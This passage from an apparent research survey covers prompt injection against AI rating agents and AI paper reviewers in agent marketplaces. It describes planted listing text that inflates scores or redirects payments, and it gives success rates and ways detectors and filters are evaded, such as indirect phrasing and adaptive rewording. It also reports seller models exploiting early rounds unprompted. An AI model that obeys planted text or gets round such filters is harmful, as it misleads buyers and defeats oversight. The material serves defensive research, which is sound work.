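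*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses small combinations of passages instead of single ones, and its guarantee requires that more than half of the combinations contain no planted text. Ten passages form 45 pairs. Two planted passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21, which is less than half. The method targets false passages, not prompt injection.

### Why a shared listing breaks the guarantee

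Both methods work only if the planted text reaches no more than a minority of the sources. Xiang and colleagues point out that if malicious passages outnumber the useful honest ones, even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone.

Each of the 20 raters works alone and returns a number, as in an isolated system, but they all read the same listing, so the planted text reaches all 20. Adding raters doesn't help, because the guarantee depends on how many sources the attacker wrote, and the new raters would read the same listing. *Design Patterns* describes a similar case, a tool for screening job applicants in which a separate model call scores each résumé. A candidate can no longer harm the others, but can still inflate their own score.

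A rater could instead score each piece of its evidence separately, but that doesn't help much either, because the seller wrote most of the pieces, including the listing, its half of the messages and the delivered work. Handling each piece separately is more useful for summarising comments, where each comment has a different author, provided the planted text hadn't already fooled most of those authors.

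Most security designs for agents protect something else. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define *judgment integrity* as the requirement

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to judge, δ is added text that doesn't change the right answer, and J is the agent's decision. They assessed several published defences against this requirement. One of them, CaMeL, fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. It fully prevents unauthorised actions but doesn't protect the agent's judgment, so it wouldn't stop a false score.

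Protections on the marketplace itself have the same gap. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, built a checking layer that blocks attacks such as swapping the address a payment goes to, but it does not cover text planted in a seller's description. In his tests, a description that told agents to redirect payments worked 99% to 100% of the time on three cheap models, 68% of the time on GPT-4o, and never on three other models.

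### Ratings tied to checkable outcomes

Software can record some facts that no wording in the listing can change, such as the price charged, the result of an automatic test, or the delay when a translation due in one hour takes three. A rating built from such facts doesn't depend on how a language model reads the seller's text.

Raters on ERC-8004 hardly use this option. Xiong and colleagues found that only 0.6% of the feedback on Base included a proof of payment, and the standard doesn't check such proofs. Proof of payment also shows only that a purchase took place. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) proposes storing reputation together with a record of how strictly each outcome was verified, because verification can range from a quick automated check to an expert's review. It also proposes separate records for different kinds of task. This design has not yet been tested.

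In Yang and colleagues' simulated market, a seller's reputation depends on how many buyers complain. The platform ignores complaints up to a threshold, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. Above the threshold, the seller's reputation falls, and it falls faster for sellers with high reputations, whose claims get less scrutiny. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under the other penalties the team tried.

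In the simulation, satisfied buyers complained 5% of the time, and the platform ignored complaint rates up to about 7.5%. Suppose 30% of misled buyers would normally complain, and planted text persuades four out of five of these not to. The complaint rate would drop to 6%, and a seller whose every claim is false would not be penalized. Yang and colleagues report the same kind of failure when real complaints become too rare to stand out from mistaken ones. Complaints therefore need to come from people or from software that compares the order with the delivery, rather than from an agent that has read the seller's text.

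Outcomes also arrive late. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language models acting as sellers showed an intent to exploit the first rounds, before feedback built up, in 43% of cases without being told to. A buyer could limit its losses by spending little on sellers with few verified outcomes. It would have to set that limit itself because, as *AgentValve* points out, a reputation score doesn't cap how much money a buyer risks.

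The main weakness of automatic tests is that they can't measure many qualities. Software can confirm that a translation is on time and complete, but not that it reads well. A neutral party also has to run the tests, because a report from the seller's own tool is still text the seller controls.

### Raters who never see the seller's text

An agent has to read a seller's listing to choose the seller, but it doesn't need the listing in its context when it writes the score. The owner's software could start a fresh context that holds only the original order and the delivered work. *Design Patterns* describes a similar step, called context minimisation, for a customer-service chatbot. Once the chatbot has turned a customer's message into a database query, the software deletes the message, so a hidden demand for a discount can't affect the quote. Applying this step to ratings is an inference from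 that example.

A rater needs the listing to tell whether the seller kept its promises. Software could copy a few of these promises, such as the price and the deadline, into fixed fields that don't allow free text. The delivered work is harder to deal with, because the rater has to read it and the seller can plant instructions in it.

A platform could also use blind raters to detect injected instructions. It would pick some raters at random within each model group, have them score without the seller's text, and compare their average score with that of the other raters. No one appears to have tried this on a marketplace, but in two studies AI reviewers scored the same papers with and without planted text, which gives an idea of the gap to expect. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed instruction on 100 papers. *SafeReview* used text from an attacker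 trained on an open reviewing model and tested it on 300 papers.

| Reviewing model | Study | Clean papers | With planted text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | Zhou and colleagues | 7.06 | 9.86 | 2.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhou and colleagues | 7.03 | 8.94 | 1.91 |
| GPT-5 | Zhou and colleagues | 5.73 | 5.93 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *SafeReview* | 5.28 | 7.54 | 2.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | *SafeReview* | 5.24 | 7.41 | 2.17 |
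| GPT-5.4 | *SafeReview* | 5.56 | 6.17 | 0.61 |

The scores are out of 10. Gaps of about 2 would be easy to notice, but the smaller ones would take many raters to detect. Suppose honest star ratings of a product have a standard deviation of 0.8, and five of the 20 raters are blind. Chance alone would then rarely produce a gap above 0.83 stars (two standard errors) between the two groups. In the example where the text works only on model A, the expected gap is 1.8 stars, so the alarm would probably go off. If a text added a quarter of a star, each group would need about 82 raters for the gap to reach two standard errors.

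An honest listing can also raise scores, for example by explaining a feature that the buyer would have missed. The platform would therefore have to compare each seller's gap with the usual gap for similar products, and it might still mistake a persuasive listing full of false claims for a good one. The alarm does detect claims that contain no command, which a filter for instructions tends to miss.

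### Test listings of known quality

The platform could list a few services of its own whose quality it knows. One might deliver a deliberately bad translation and include a command in its listing to give it top scores. Any rater that gives it a 5 has probably followed the command. The closest precedent is the hidden instruction that ICML's organisers put in every submission, which identified reviewers who used a language model. Using such listings to check raters is an inference, and no one seems to have published a test of the method on ratings.

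A platform can learn more by testing many raters that use the same model than by testing one. A rater that follows a text's instructions 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a single test, and the platform would need nine tests for a 95% chance of catching it. If 20 raters on the same model each take one test, the platform can estimate how often the text works across the group, provided it knows which model each rater uses.

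The main weakness of a test is that it covers only the wording it uses. Zhou and colleagues found that the instruction in the table hardly changed GPT-5's ratings, but text laid out as a reviewing guideline raised its average by 1.24 points. A platform that tested only the first wording would have called GPT-5 raters safe. Real customers also lose time and money on test listings. The platform would have to refund the money, and agents or their owners may learn to recognise the listings.

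### Holding back sudden, uniform jumps

In *SafeReview*, planted text made four AI reviewers running on the same model give much more similar ratings. Across 140 papers, the average standard deviation of their ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.09. On more than half of the papers, all four gave the same score, almost always 6, the lowest that counted as acceptance. The 140 papers were ones on which the team's defence had worked, so the drop across all papers may be smaller.

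A platform could hold back new ratings for a few days and check whether they have suddenly become higher and more alike. It would have to check each model group separately. In the 20-rater example, the text works only on model A, so twelve ratings are 5s and eight are 2s. The ratings become more spread out overall, even though those from model A are all the same.

An excellent product also gets uniform 5s, so the check could flag it by mistake. A jump in ratings over time is better evidence, especially if it follows an edit to the listing, but a seller who plants the text on the first day has no earlier ratings to compare. The seller could also ask for "a 4 or a 5" to keep some variety. The check can't work for agents with a single rater. *SafeReview* reports the pattern in scores, but using it to hold back ratings is an inference.

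### Filters for injected instructions

A filter looks for instructions in the seller's text and flags or deletes them. There is more evidence about how filters affect scores than there is for any other design in this section. Zhou and colleagues tested filters with DeepSeek-Chat as the reviewer, on 100 papers that scored an average of 7.06 without planted text.

| Set-up | Attacks detected | Average score | Papers more than 1.5 points too high | Papers more than 1.5 points too low |
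|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt looks for attacks and scores the paper | 99 | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| A separate detector deletes the text before scoring | 97 | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |
| One prompt, against text written to avoid detection | 24 | 8.11 | 30 | 1 |

Without a filter, the planted text raised the average to 10. The separate detector worked much better than the single prompt, probably because the reviewer never saw the text the detector deleted. For the last row, the researchers asked a model to write text that a detector would miss, with no trial and error. Nine of those papers got a perfect score without being caught. The researchers didn't report how the separate detector did against this evasive text, so that detector may hold up better.

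*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* had more encouraging results when it tested two detectors on 200 papers with injected instructions rewritten in ten styles. One caught all the attacks but also flagged 5% of clean papers. The other, GPT-4o, flagged no clean papers and caught 95% of the attacks, but it caught only 65% of those phrased as indirect statements of fact, the style a careful seller would choose. Styles prepared in advance are also easier to detect than text that an attacker keeps rewriting until it gets through.

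A 5% false-alarm rate is a problem for a marketplace where most sellers are honest. If 10 of 1,000 sellers plant text, this detector would catch all 10 and also flag about 50 honest sellers. The harm depends on what happens after a flag. In *SafeReview*'s comparison, an off-the-shelf filter, PromptGuard 2, gave the minimum rating to any paper it flagged, and 88.1% of papers good enough to accept were rejected as a result. The attack seems to have added text to good and bad papers alike, so many of these flags were probably correct and the damage came from the penalty. A rival who can get text onto a good seller's page could use such a rule to lower that seller's rating, so deleting the flagged text is safer than penalizing the seller.

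Some filters look for text that a language model finds improbable, which can catch the strings of odd characters that automated searches produce. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, such a filter had an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.82, where 1 means no missed attacks or false alarms, but an attacker can search for strings that also read naturally. In tests of 19 models, *INFUSE* found that filters built to catch harmful chat messages do poorly on text planted in an agent's surroundings.

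Owners can also warn the rater to ignore instructions in the listing. In *INFUSE*, strengthening the instructions was the most effective single defence, though its effect on ordinary work varied between models. Warnings did less well in tests on scores. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* found that a warning did not solve the problem, because the attacker's text reaches the model through the same channel as the warning and can override it. In *SafeReview*, a reviewer with such a warning still accepted 43.6% of the weak papers under attack.

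*SafeReview*'s defence trains the reviewing model to give the same review with and without the planted text, which is close to what Qu and colleagues ask for. Under the strongest attack, the trained model wrongly accepted 45.3% of weak papers, compared with 56.4% for the untrained model. The rate without an attack was 30.1%. The gain is modest, and only someone who can train the rater's model can use this defence.

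A filter's published success rate is a poor guide to how well it will stop a seller who adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A seller can often adapt in the same way, by submitting different wordings and seeing which listings the platform flags. Maloyan found that combining several defences helps protect AI judges but doesn't fully solve the problem.

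*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one defence that withstood an adapting attacker. The attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which searched each reply for the secrets before sending it, let none through in 15,000 attacks. Ratings can't be checked by searching for an exact string, because a false 5 looks the same as an honest one. The nearest equivalent is software that compares the score with the delivery record and holds back, say, a 5 for punctuality on a translation that arrived two hours late.
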